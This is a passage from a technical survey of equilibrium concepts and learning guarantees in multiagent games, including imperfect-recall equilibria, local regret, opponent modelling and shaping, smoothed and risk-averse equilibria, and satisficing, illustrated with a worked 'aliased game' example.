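A driver earns 6 by passing two identical exits and leaving at the third, and earns nothing otherwise. A driver who continues with probability c at each exit expects 6c²(1 − c). A driver who always leaves gains nothing by continuing just once, because they then leave at the second exit. Always leaving is therefore a causal equilibrium, but it isn't an evidential one, because continuing with probability 2/3 at every exit would earn 8/9 on average. Column is in the same position at (1, 0), because it must play L twice on one trip to gain anything.

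In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) prove that causal equilibria in one-player games are exactly the points that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a maximum. The 2024 paper extends the result to several players, so causal equilibria are the first-order stationary profiles of these games. Lambert and colleagues had shown that every game with imperfect recall has a causal equilibrium.

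Evidential equilibria may not exist. When each player has only one information set, as in a trip of the aliased game, an evidential equilibrium is the same as a restricted equilibrium, and the aliased game has no restricted equilibrium. The 2024 paper gives a similar example, a penalty shoot-out with an absentminded shooter. The shoot-out has no evidential equilibrium if the shooter's payoff for a blocked shot to the left is below 3.

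If Column recognised s₀, it would meet each information set at most once per trip, and the two theories would agree. The profile in which every probability is 1/2 would then pass both tests but still not be a restricted equilibrium, because Column could gain by changing both of its choices together, though not by changing only one. Such failures to coordinate can lose a player a large payoff. In another example from the 2024 paper, a player does best to choose right twice, but choosing left twice, for a payoff of 1, is also an equilibrium under both theories, however large the payoff for choosing right twice.

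The causal version makes sense for a distributed system whose parts act separately. It is harder to justify for a learner that stores a single number q, because changing q changes its behaviour on every visit. The evidential comparison therefore describes what the learner is able to do, while the causal comparison describes only what its gradient measures.

### The case for local goals

Daskalakis (2022) argues in *Non-Concave Games* that game theory has relied too heavily on concave payoffs, an assumption as restrictive in games as in single-agent optimization. He asks what solution concepts would be "meaningful, universal, and tractable" without it. Restricted equilibria are not universal, as the aliased game shows. Equilibria in lotteries always exist, but they may need infinitely many policies and are hard to compute in general.

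A first-order stationary profile always exists when payoffs are smooth and strategy spaces are convex and compact. But exact stationary profiles can be hard to find, so researchers have looked for weaker local goals that simple learners can reach.

#### Local regret

Hazan and colleagues proposed one such goal in 2017. They measure how steep a learner's payoff was at the policies it played, rather than comparing the learner with the best fixed policy. For each round, they average the payoff functions of the last w rounds and take the slope of that average at the current policy, leaving out any part that points out of the policy space. The local regret is the sum of the squared slopes over all T rounds.

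The averaging is necessary because an adversary can reverse the slope at random from one round to the next, too fast for any learner to follow. Hazan and colleagues prove that every learner has local regret of at least order T/w² against such an adversary. Their algorithm matches this bound by climbing the slope of the recent average after each round until the slope is nearly zero.

When all agents have low local regret, play reaches a smoothed local equilibrium at some point. There, no agent can change its policy to improve, to first order, its average result against the others' last w policies. Hazan and colleagues connect this to the common technique of training an image generator against past opponents as well as the latest one.

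Averaging changes the goal considerably in the aliased game. Suppose the players cycle through the four corners by best replies and w = 4. Over any four consecutive episodes, p and q both average 1/2, so Row's averaged slope is zero. Column's is 2q − 1, which points outwards at q = 0 and q = 1. Both players therefore have no local regret after the first four episodes, and Column earns 1/2 on average. They also have no local regret if they stay at p = q = 1/2, where Column earns 1/4. Local regret doesn't distinguish this cycle from staying at p = q = 1/2, although Column's external regret does.

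More recent work extends the idea to changing environments. *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026) shows that a learner with low local regret plays policies that are nearly first-order optimal against what its opponents actually did. Its bounds grow with how much the payoffs vary over time, so they are most useful when the opponents change slowly. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) uses a local form of regret for opponents who react to earlier play. The payoffs in that setting are non-convex because they contain products of an agent's strategies in consecutive rounds, much as the square makes Column's payoff non-convex.

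#### Local correlated equilibria

Another approach keeps the joint distributions of correlated equilibrium but considers only small deviations. In *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games* (Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024), a deviation is a rule that takes the policy an agent would have played and moves it by at most a distance δ, such as "always raise q by 0.1, or as far as possible". A joint distribution is an ε-approximate local equilibrium if no agent gains more than ε on average from any rule in a chosen set.

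Cai and colleagues prove that when all players use online gradient descent, the record of their play approaches such an equilibrium, provided that ε is not much smaller than δ². This limit comes from treating the payoff as linear near the current policy. If the slope changes at a rate of at most L, this approximation is off by at most Lδ²/2 within distance δ. Reaching a smaller ε is NP-hard in general, even with one player.

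In the aliased game, Column's slope changes at rate L = 2, so the error is at most δ². This is exactly what Column could gain by moving a distance δ from the centre. With δ = 0.1 the gain is 0.01, so p = q = 1/2 counts as a local equilibrium to within the permitted error. Column can gain 0.25 only by moving 0.5, which the definition excludes. The tolerance explains why Cai and colleagues list local Nash equilibria as always existing, while Kosohorská and colleagues, who require exact equilibria, do not.

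The profile (1, 0) also passes, since raising q from 0 to 0.1 gains only 0.01. A local correlated equilibrium can therefore leave Column with nothing, which vanishing external regret would rule out.

*First-order (coarse) correlated equilibria in non-concave games* (Ahunbay, 2024) explains why gradient play satisfies local conditions of this kind even when it never settles. For any smooth function h of the joint policy, the agents can consider small deviations in the direction that increases h. Away from the edges, the first-order gain from these deviations, summed over the agents, equals the rate at which gradient play itself changes h. The total change in h stays bounded however long the run is, so the average gain goes to zero as the run gets longer. For example, with h = q, Column cannot gain to first order by raising q slightly throughout a long run that stays inside the square.

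Much of Ahunbay's proof deals with the edges of the policy space. The proof covers common policy spaces such as boxes and sets of action probabilities. The full result also requires all players to use the same step sizes. If only some of them do, the result still holds for functions h that depend only on those players' policies.

*Expected Variational Inequalities* (2025) removes the limit on distance and judges deviations of any size by their first-order effects. Independent learners can then reach an approximate equilibrium in a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the problem and the accuracy required. But the first-order effect of a large deviation can be very different from its real effect. At the centre of the aliased game, moving to a corner has a first-order effect of zero but a real gain of 1/4.

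### Reaching a stationary profile on purpose

Special algorithms can find first-order stationary profiles where gradient play would not. Kosohorská and colleagues prove that one of these, STON'R, which earlier researchers had designed for two-player zero-sum problems, converges to such profiles in games with any number of players. In the aliased game with slips, it could converge only to p = q = 1/2. It would then overcome the outward spiral but leave Column at its worst reply.

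In *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026) consider learning rules that move continuously and stop at every stationary profile. They prove that if the set of stationary profiles contains a loop, no such rule can make the whole set a stable attractor that draws play from every starting point, because the loop, unlike the space of joint policies, cannot shrink continuously to a point. Their example is a quadratic zero-sum game on a box, whose stationary profiles form a six-edged loop and one isolated point. The result still holds under small changes to the payoffs.

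The aliased game without slips has no loop, but its three separate stationary profiles lead to a similar problem. If all three were stable and together attracted every starting point, they would divide the square into three disjoint open regions, which is impossible because the square is connected. With slips, only the centre is stationary, so this obstacle disappears. A learning rule could then be stable there, but Column would have to stop moving in the direction that raises its own payoff.

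## Best response to the opponents actually met

At every first-order stationary profile of the aliased game, Column earns either 1/4 or 0. Yet if Column knew Row's policy, it could always earn at least 1/2 by playing the side Row favours. Some researchers therefore judge a learner by what it earns against the opponents it is likely to meet, whether or not any player's policy converges.

### What is multiagent learning for?

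Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, called the work on learning in stochastic games exciting but flawed, because researchers had not made clear which problem they were solving. Their later essay, *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (2006), separates five aims:

- Computational: using learning to calculate equilibria or other properties of a game.
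- Descriptive: modelling how people, animals or organisations learn.
- Normative: finding learning rules that are in equilibrium with one another.
- Prescriptive, cooperative: coordinating a team whose members share a reward.
- Prescriptive, non-cooperative: designing an agent that earns a high reward among agents with aims of their own.

Under the last aim, the designer has to say which opponents the agent should do well against and why those opponents are worth considering. Shoham and colleagues do not treat convergence to an equilibrium as a goal in itself under this aim.

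Shoham and colleagues give the example of a rock-paper-scissors championship held in Toronto in 2005, with 495 entrants. An equilibrium player breaks even on average against everybody, so equilibrium play is a poor strategy for winning a tournament. The winner claimed to have read his opponents' minds. Shoham and colleagues still expect two computer programs that play each other for long enough to end up near the equilibrium. Their doubts are about complex games, where no player can consider every strategy.

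Their other example shows that a learner may also be a teacher. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down is better for the row player whatever the column player does. But a column player who gets used to Down will play Left, and the row player will earn 2. The row player can earn 3 instead by always playing Up, which teaches the column player to choose Right.

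The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the essay in 2007 with replies. Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, objected that the essay was still too close to game theory. In simulated robot soccer, 22 players make decisions ten times a second with incomplete information, and Stone saw little hope of identifying an equilibrium or any other optimal solution. He also pointed out that teaching works only if the other agents learn.

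Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, agreed that there had been a "rush to equilibrium", but they objected to the rock-paper-scissors example because somebody has to win a tournament, and the winner need not have played an equilibrium strategy. They would ask whether the entrants as a whole resembled an equilibrium, that is, whether no strategy would have beaten them on average. They also noted that trying to teach an opponent is pointless in a large population with random pairings, since a player will rarely meet the same opponent again.

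### Three guarantees, and AWESOME's two

In 2004, Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, turned the last of the five aims into guarantees about payoffs. They had two complaints about Bowling and Veloso's rational and convergent learners. Both properties concern how an agent plays rather than what it earns, and neither promises anything against an opponent that never settles. They proposed that a learner should meet three conditions:

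- **Targeted optimality.** Against any opponent in a class that the designer has chosen, its average payoff is at least V − ε, where V is the average payoff of a best response to that opponent.
- **Compatibility.** When both players run the algorithm, its average payoff is at least E − ε. Here E is the lowest payoff it receives in any Nash equilibrium that is not Pareto dominated by another, meaning that no other equilibrium is better for one player and at least as good for both.
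- **Safety.** Against any opponent, its average payoff is at least its security level minus ε.

The learner must meet each condition with probability at least 1 − δ, after a learning period that grows only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of outcomes and the range of payoffs.

In *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007) changed the second condition to one that does not refer to equilibria. Their version requires the payoffs in self-play to be Pareto efficient, meaning that no other outcome gives one player more without giving the other less.

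*AWESOME* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2007) stayed closer to Bowling and Veloso. The name stands for "Adapt When Everybody is Stationary, Otherwise Move to Equilibrium", where a "stationary" player keeps to one memoryless policy. With probability 1, AWESOME converges to a best response if all the other players eventually become stationary, and to a Nash equilibrium in self-play. It works for any finite number of players and actions, and it needs to observe only the other players' actions, not the probabilities with which they choose them. But it assumes that the game is known and has only one state, and that every copy computes the same equilibrium before play starts.

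To apply these conditions to the aliased game, count each trip from s₀ and back as one round:

| Condition | What it requires for Column |
|---|---|
| Targeted optimality, when Row always uses p = 0.6 | 0.6 per trip, by always playing L |
| Compatibility by equilibrium payoffs | no benchmark, because there is no restricted equilibrium |
| Compatibility by Pareto efficiency | nothing, because every outcome of a zero-sum game is efficient |
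| Safety with a memoryless policy | 1/4 per trip |
| Safety with a new lottery for each trip | 1/2 per trip |
| AWESOME in self-play | cannot start without an equilibrium |

Targeted optimality and safety therefore still apply when there is no equilibrium. If both players are safe and Column is memoryless, the average payment must end up between about 1/4 and 1/2, but nothing narrows the range further. Holding a new lottery for each trip restores the equilibrium. Compatibility defined by equilibrium payoffs then requires an average payment of 1/2, and AWESOME has an equilibrium to fall back on.

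### How a learner tests its opponent

Powers and Shoham's first algorithm, MetaStrategy, has memoryless opponents as its target class. It works as follows:

1. Start with a "bully" policy, the one that would earn most if the opponent replied to it as well as possible. Play it for a block of τ rounds.
2. Continue for a second, longer period. If the bully policy earns less than it should, switch at some point, chosen at random, to a best response to the opponent's record so far.
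3. Compare how often the opponent used each action in the first τ rounds and in the latest τ rounds. If the frequencies are close, treat the opponent as memoryless and adopt a best response to its whole record.
4. If they are not close, keep the bully policy if it is still in use and has earned its target. Otherwise, reply in each round to the opponent's most recent actions.
5. From then on, watch the average payoff. If it falls clearly below the security level, play the safest policy for a while before trying again.

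For Column in the aliased game, the bully policy is q = 1/2, which is also its safest. Suppose Row always uses p = 0.6. Column earns 1/4 per trip while it explores, Row passes the test in step 3, and Column changes to always playing L. The main risk is that Row happens to play D more often than U during the exploration, so that Column picks the wrong side and earns 0.4. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the probability of this after n observations is at most

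exp(−2n × 0.1²),

which falls to 1% at about 230 observations. If p were 0.51, Column would need about 23,000, but a wrong choice would then lose it only 0.02 per trip.

The test itself needs more data. For a similar test in their later algorithm, PCM(S), Powers and colleagues prove that blocks of

(2/ε²) ln(4Mn/δ)

rounds are long enough for n players with at most M actions each. Here ε is the largest difference in frequencies that the test tolerates, and δ is the probability of misclassifying somebody. With two players, two actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 1,150 rounds. PCM(S) must also recognise copies of itself. Every copy therefore plays one action for a whole block and a different one for the next, which a memoryless opponent is very unlikely to do by chance.

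After every epoch, AWESOME checks whether all players' action frequencies match the precomputed equilibrium and, if not, whether they match those of the previous epoch. If neither holds, it discards what it has learned and restarts. With a fixed tolerance, random variation in play would eventually make it restart however steady the others were, so it could never settle. Conitzer and Sandholm therefore tighten the tolerance over time, but lengthen the epochs so quickly that there is a positive probability of never restarting again.

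Both groups also ran experiments, all on games with one state. In Powers and Shoham's tournaments of 200,000-round matches, MetaStrategy earned the highest average against every type of opponent except itself. With payoffs ranging from −1 to 1, PCM(S) averaged 0.496 in two-player self-play, Q-learning 0.400 and WoLF-PHC 0.389. Researchers now run such tournaments between learners that try to influence one another.

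A frequency test can miss an obvious pattern. If Row alternates between U and D from one trip to the next, its frequencies are the same in every long block, so the test treats it as a memoryless player with p = 1/2. Column's reply to those frequencies earns 1/2, but Column would earn 1 if it noticed the pattern and alternated between L and R in step with Row.

### Opponents with a memory

To account for such patterns, Powers and Shoham, in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory* (2005), widened the target class to opponents whose action probabilities depend on the last k rounds. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's previous action, belongs to this class with k = 1. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Defection is the best reply to every memoryless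 opponent, but against tit-for-tat, constant defection averages 1 and constant cooperation averages 3. Minimizing external regret also leads to defection here, because external regret ignores how the opponent reacts.

A larger class of opponents is harder to learn about. Some opponents cooperate until the other player defects once and then defect forever. A learner can distinguish such an opponent from one that always cooperates only by defecting, which ends any chance of lasting cooperation. To make the target achievable, Powers and Shoham suggest either excluding opponents of this kind or requiring only the best payoff still available after an initial period of exploration.

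That period grows exponentially with k. When two players have two actions each, a round has four possible outcomes, so there are four histories to sample when k = 1 and 1,024 when k = 5. An opponent that rarely takes some action can make the period even longer.

Their algorithm, Manipulator, replaces MetaStrategy's best response with one based on what the opponent did after each history of length k. It also replaces the bully policy with Godfather, a strategy Michael Littman and Peter Stone devised in 2001. Godfather offers the opponent a deal worth more than its security level and punishes it for refusing. Manipulator had the best results in nearly all the games tested but did less well in the most adversarial ones, such as matching pennies, where there is no deal to offer.

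Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, extend the theory to games with several states. A K-memory strategy chooses action probabilities from the current state and the last K steps. They prove that

- if every opponent uses a K-memory strategy, some deterministic K-memory strategy is a best response, even compared with strategies that remember everything;
- if the opponents' memories differ in length, a memory as long as the longest is enough;
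- for every K, the game has a Nash equilibrium in K-memory strategies.

This is because the last K steps can count as part of the state. The agent then faces an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has a deterministic optimal policy.

The results are less favourable when the agent knows only that its opponent has drawn one of several such strategies. Suppose an opponent in matching pennies secretly picks a coin that lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time and uses it for the whole match. The best guess depends on whether heads have outnumbered tails since the match began, which no memory of fixed length can track. Zhu and Lin show that finding a best response to an opponent drawn this way is as hard as solving a Markov decision process with a hidden context. That problem is a special case of planning with hidden states, and planning with hidden states is undecidable in general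 over an infinite horizon. Researchers suspect that the special case is not much easier, but nobody has proved that it is equally hard. An agent that may meet any of several known types of opponent faces this problem, so a target class can be difficult even when each of its members is simple.

Zhu and Lin assume that every agent sees the state. In the aliased game, a little memory can stand in for seeing it. Let Column remember only its own last action, start with L or R at random, and afterwards repeat its last action with probability r. Against any memoryless Row, it earns

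(r/2)p + (r/2)(1 − p) = r/2

per trip. With r = 0.9 that is 0.45, and Column can get as close to 1/2 as it likes without a lottery or a signal that a new trip has begun.

If Row can remember Column's last action, however, Column earns nothing. Row plays D after L and U after R, and so loses nothing in either sL or sR. The safety levels of 1/4 and 1/2 therefore hold only against a Row that cannot react to Column's choice in s₀. If "any opponent" includes a Row with one step of memory, Column's security level is zero.

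### Opponents who learn

An opponent that is itself learning may fit none of these classes, because its behaviour can depend on the whole history of play. It can also exploit a player that only adapts to it, as Yu-Han Chang and Leslie Kaelbling showed in 2002 with an algorithm that exploited policy hill-climbers. In the aliased game, suppose Column always plays the side that Row has used more often. If Row knows this, it can play the side it has used less often on every trip. Row's frequencies then stay almost even, so Row passes a frequency test indefinitely while Column earns nothing. Only a check on Column's own earnings, such as step 5 of MetaStrategy, would bring Column's average back up to about 1/4.

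Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, demonstrated the problem in neural networks playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They trained an agent against randomly chosen opponents that remembered only the previous round, until it could work out a good reply to each within a 100-round episode. They then froze this agent's weights and trained a second agent against it. Because the first agent adapted so well within an episode, the second learned to extort it, steering it into cooperating on unfair terms and taking the larger share of the rewards.

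Powers and colleagues anticipated this complaint. They argue that an opponent that knows how the learner works may use that knowledge to coordinate with it, and that the safety guarantee limits the damage in adversarial games. But they also show that an opponent can exploit this guarantee. In the game of Chicken, a player who dares while the other yields gets 4 and the other gets 1; if both dare, both get nothing. A safe learner must secure at least 1, so an opponent that always dares will force it to yield. Two safe learners are therefore never in equilibrium in this game, because each would do better by replacing its algorithm with "always dare".

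#### Anticipating how the others learn

Another answer is to model the opponent's learning as well as its current policy. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) explains that in the best-known method, learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA, 2018), an agent accounts for how its own actions will change the opponent's next update. Model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS, 2022) instead treats a long series of the opponent's updates as one learning problem. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), it therefore needs no explicit model of the opponent.

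The aliased game shows why the length of this lookahead matters. Suppose that Row is a naive learner, which takes a step of size α down its slope after each trip and so moves from p to p − α(2q − 1). If Column keeps the same q, it will earn

g(p, q) − α(2q − 1)²

on the next trip. At p = 1/2 this equals 1/4 + (1 − 4α)(q − 1/2)². If α is above 1/4, the parabola opens downwards, and a Column that looks one trip ahead will choose q = 1/2. Row then has no slope to follow, so both players stay where they are and Column earns 1/4.

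If Column looked further ahead, it would see that it can keep alternating between L and R. Playing L earns it p and pushes Row's probability down to p − α. Playing R next earns it 1 − p + α and pushes Row back to p. The two plays earn 1 + α in total, or slightly more than 1/2 each. A Column that replied to Row's current policy would do equally well, so anticipation gains nothing against this Row. A short lookahead cuts Column's earnings by at least half.

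Anticipation is more useful in games where both players can gain. Weis and colleagues took two agents that had learned to extort and trained them against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation until both cooperated. Learners also came to cooperate in a single stage of training when they spent half their episodes against one another and half against random opponents that remembered only the previous round. Learners that met only other learners, or were told whom they were facing, ended up defecting against each other, apparently because they no longer needed to work out from an opponent's behaviour how to respond to it.

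Most earlier methods need information that a real opponent would keep private, such as its policy, rewards or learning rule. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a network to act as the learning rule. After each match, the network uses the agent's own record and payoff table to update the agent's policy. It was trained to maximize the agent's average payoff over series of 100 matches against copies of itself, naive learners and two nearly constant opponents. In tournaments on five games, including the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and Chicken, the rule ranked first both on average score and in self-play, even though some of its rivals could see their opponents' policies.

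Lee and colleagues recognised that a high average against these opponents would not protect the rule from an opponent designed to beat it. They therefore added six rounds of training inspired by PSRO, each with a new exploiter of the current rule. Each round adds one learning opponent to the target class. The only exploiters in the class are still those that training has found, so there is no guarantee against the next exploiter.

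## Smoothed, satisficing and simplified responses

Restricted equilibrium, low regret and targeted optimality all compare an agent with the best policy it could have played. A limited agent may be unable to find that policy, or finding it may not be worth the effort. The economist Herbert Simon raised this objection to theories of rational choice in the 1950s, and game theorists have since tried to include this limitation in the definition of equilibrium. In some definitions, agents respond with a little noise or stop searching once they find a good enough policy. In others, they respond optimally to a simplified model of the other agents.

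### Responding with noise

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium in 1995. Each agent plays every action with positive probability, plays better actions more often than worse ones, and changes its probabilities continuously as payoffs change. The usual version is the logit response, in which the probability of an action worth u is proportional to exp(u/τ). An agent whose two actions are worth 1 and 0 picks the better one 73% of the time when τ = 1 and more than 99.99% of the time when τ = 0.1. In equilibrium, all agents respond in this way to one another's actual probabilities.

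The same behaviour results from rewarding randomness. The entropy of a choice between two actions with probabilities q and 1 − q is

H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q),

which is zero for a certain choice and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for an even one. As Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, explain, the logit response is the policy that maximizes expected payoff plus τ times entropy. Adding this bonus is called entropy regularization. In a matrix game it leaves each agent with exactly one best policy, which changes continuously with the others' policies, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees an equilibrium for every positive τ.

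This argument relies on payoffs that are linear in an agent's own policy, and Column's payoff in the aliased game is not. Suppose that Column maximizes g + τH(q) on each trip and Row minimizes g − τH(p). The second derivative of Column's objective in q is

2 − τ/(q(1 − q)),

which is never more than 2 − 4τ. If τ is at least 1/2, Column's objective is therefore concave. Row's always is. Neither player has a slope to climb at p = q = 1/2, so this profile is an equilibrium of the smoothed game.

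If τ is below 1/2, there is no equilibrium:

1. Row's best policy is p = 1/(1 + exp((2q − 1)/τ)). It is below 1/2 when q is above 1/2, and above 1/2 when q is below.
2. Column's best policy leans towards the side Row favours. Swapping q for 1 − q leaves the entropy unchanged, but g is larger by (2p − 1)(2q − 1) when Column leans Row's way.
3. These two requirements conflict unless p = 1/2, and Row plays p = 1/2 only if q = 1/2.
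4. Against p = 1/2, the second derivative of Column's objective at q = 1/2 is 2 − 4τ. This is positive, so q = 1/2 is at the bottom of a valley and Column would rather move away.

With τ = 0.3, for example, Column has two best replies to p = 1/2, about 0.95 and 0.05, and its best reply jumps from one to the other as p passes 1/2. Weak smoothing therefore moves the best replies slightly away from 0 and 1 but doesn't remove the jump between them.

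Closing it takes heavy smoothing. At τ = 1/2, an even mixture earns Column a bonus of 0.35, which is more than the 0.25 it loses by mixing instead of committing to a side. If the designer gives the bonus at both steps of the trip, τ need only be 1/4, but the total bonus is the same. The bonus is an artificial reward of the kind found in implicit games, and Column's real earnings in the smoothed equilibrium are still 1/4 per trip.

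#### Smoothing one action at a time

Column could instead apply the logit response to single actions, with the rest of its own policy held fixed. As with pooled regret, the total advantage of L over R is 2(p + q − 1), so Column would play

q = 1/(1 + exp(−2(p + q − 1)/τ)).

Both players' responses are now continuous, and a fixed point exists for every positive τ. In this game the only fixed point is p = q = 1/2.

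Rearranged, Column's equation is 2(p + q − 1) = τ ln(q/(1 − q)), which is also the first-order condition for maximizing g + τH(q). Column's slope is therefore zero at the same points under both kinds of smoothing, but only maximization requires Column to be at a peak. When τ is below 1/2, however small, the fixed point puts Column in the valley. The fixed point is a smoothed form of first-order stationarity and does not imply that Column's policy as a whole is good.

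Smoothing helps gradient learners settle. Without it, they spiral away from the centre of the aliased game. The entropy bonus reduces the real part of the eigenvalues from 1 to 1 − 4τ, so learners that start close enough to the centre spiral inwards once τ exceeds 1/4. When τ is between 1/4 and 1/2, they converge to a profile that is not even an equilibrium of the smoothed game. Convergence under entropy regularization is therefore weak evidence that learners have found an equilibrium.

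### When randomness has a price

An entropy bonus rewards agents for randomizing. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, consider what happens when randomizing lowers an agent's utility. In their model, each player chooses a program, and the player's utility depends on the program's complexity as well as on the actions played. Complexity can mean running time, memory, program size or the use of random numbers.

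In one version of rock-paper-scissors, a player loses 1 from their payoff for using a deterministic program and 2 for using a randomized one. Whatever the opponent does, some deterministic program earns at least as much as any randomized one before the deduction, and its deduction is smaller, so neither player will randomize. But rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium in deterministic strategies, so this version has no equilibrium, and the same is true however small the difference between the two deductions is.

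An equilibrium can disappear even if randomness is not penalized directly. Suppose that the first 10,000 steps of computation carry no penalty and the only source of randomness is a fair coin. A program that always stops within T tosses can produce only probabilities of the form m/2^T, which excludes 1/3. An exactly even choice among three actions therefore requires a program that sometimes runs past the 10,000-step limit, and playing Rock at once avoids that penalty. This failure matters little in practice. A program that plays Rock if it has not chosen an action after 10,000 tosses comes extremely close to the right probabilities, so the players are in an approximate equilibrium.

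According to the summary in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015), equilibria in these games always exist if randomization is free. The game with the aliased Column has no equilibrium even though Column can randomize for free, because Column must draw again at every step. A lottery before play restores an equilibrium, but charging for the draw would remove it again, because against p = 1/2, always playing L earns as much as the lottery and costs less.

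Penalizing memory use can also create equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, standard theory predicts constant defection. In Halpern and Pass's version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. A player facing tit-for-tat would like to defect only in the last round, for an extra 2, but must count the rounds to know when it comes. If players discount each round by a factor of 0.9, those 2 points are worth about 0.01 at the start of a 50-round game. If using the memory needed to count lowers a player's payoff by more than that, tit-for-tat is an equilibrium.

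The model assumes that players already know the computational cost of every program and which program is best. Halpern and Pass also acknowledge that suitable costs can turn any computable strategy profile into an equilibrium. The costs must therefore come from measurements of the agent, or the equilibrium concept will fit whatever the agent does.

### Adding caution

Gonzales and colleagues combine smoothing with risk aversion. In their concept, the risk-sensitive quantal response equilibrium, each agent allows for the possibility that the others will not play as expected. In one common form, an agent values an uncertain payoff u at

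−(1/λ) ln E[exp(−λu)],

where the average E is over the other agents' actions and λ measures risk aversion. As λ approaches zero this becomes the ordinary expected payoff, and as λ grows it approaches the worst case. The agent maximizes this value plus an entropy bonus, and can treat uncertainty about the next state with similar caution.

Suppose two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Hare always yields 2. Stag yields 4 if the partner also hunts stag, and nothing otherwise. A risk-neutral hunter prefers stag if the partner hunts stag more than half the time. A risk-averse hunter with λ = 1 prefers it only if the partner does so at least 88% of the time.

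Risk aversion can give the aliased game an equilibrium without any smoothing. Against p = 1/2, a Column that always plays L gets 1 or 0 depending on Row's action, while at q = 1/2 it expects 1/4 whichever action Row takes. Once λ exceeds about 2.44, Column prefers the 1/4, although this is half of what it could expect to earn, because it doesn't depend on Row's action. If Row is equally risk-averse, it still prefers p = 1/2, so the centre, p = q = 1/2, becomes an equilibrium.

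#### Guarantees and experiments

The algorithm in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* estimates long-term values from past episodes, adds a bonus for unfamiliar situations, and solves for the cautious, smoothed equilibrium in each state. It can handle very large state spaces because it assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features.

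The main theorem bounds the most that any agent could gain in each episode by switching to its best cautious, smoothed response. Added up over K episodes of H steps, these gains grow at most in proportion to

H(1 + τ ln |A|) × √(K d³ H³),

where |A| is the number of actions, plus a term for approximation errors. (Logarithmic factors and a constant for the treatment of environmental risk are left out.) The average gain per episode therefore shrinks like 1/√K until only the approximation errors remain. More smoothing makes the bound looser.

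In return, the policies become less sensitive to errors in the estimated values. Exact equilibria can be extremely sensitive to these errors. For example, if two agents earn 1 each for meeting at one place and α each for meeting at another, the usual rules for selecting an equilibrium switch from the first place to the second as α passes 1. When α is near 1, a tiny error in estimating it can therefore reverse the policy. Gonzales and colleagues assume the equilibrium is unique and prove that the smoothed policies change at most in proportion to the error. But uniqueness requires enough regularization. With α = 1 and smoothing alone, the meeting game has one logit equilibrium if τ is at least 1/2 and three if τ is smaller.

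They tested the algorithm on a stag hunt played on a nine-by-nine grid and on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. In the stag hunt, the most risk-averse pairs settled on hunting hare and earned about 20 as a team, while the least risk-averse settled on hunting stag and earned about 60. When the partner sometimes took a fixed action instead of following its policy, the hare hunters' returns fell only a little, but the stag hunters' returns fell sharply.

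Risk aversion hurt performance less in Overcooked. With a partner that ignored its policy 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their normal return, while risk-neutral agents and those trained with exact equilibria kept less than 40%. Moderately risk-averse agents also earned two to three times as much with unfamiliar partners as agents trained with exact equilibria did. Agents with smoothing but no risk aversion did about as well with unfamiliar partners as the exact-equilibrium agents, which suggests that the robustness came from risk aversion.

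None of this extends to aliasing, because the algorithm solves a separate small game in each state, so an agent must be able to choose its action probabilities in each state independently of the others. The linear features simplify the world the agent learns about but don't limit how its policies can vary between states.

### Stopping at good enough

Simon's alternative to maximizing was satisficing, which means searching until an option meets a set standard and then stopping. The simplest standard is an aspiration level, a payoff the agent is content with.

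Suppose that Column in the aliased game demands at least c per trip, where c is between 0 and 1, and Row accepts a loss of up to r. If c is no higher than r, both are satisfied when Column always plays L and Row plays p = c. If c is higher than r, no profile satisfies both. So this kind of goal can be met whenever the demands are compatible, but it does little to determine the outcome, since demands of 0.1 and 0.9 are equally achievable if Row accepts them.

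Satisfied players may also overlook large gains. At p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, Column earns 0.34. If it demands only 0.3, it will keep its strategy, although it would earn 0.9 by always playing L. Raising its demand after every success would avoid this, but if Row does the same, the two will soon demand more than they can both get.

Another standard is the rank of an action. *Satisficing Equilibrium* (2024) considers profiles in which each agent, without randomizing, plays one of its k best actions against the others' actions. Rock-paper-scissors has such a profile with k = 2, because if both players choose Rock, each is playing its second-best action. With many agents, all but an exponentially small fraction of games have a profile in which every agent plays a best or second-best action. In the aliased game, Column has only two deterministic policies, so this standard with k = 2 would accept anything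 Column does.

#### Satisficing paths

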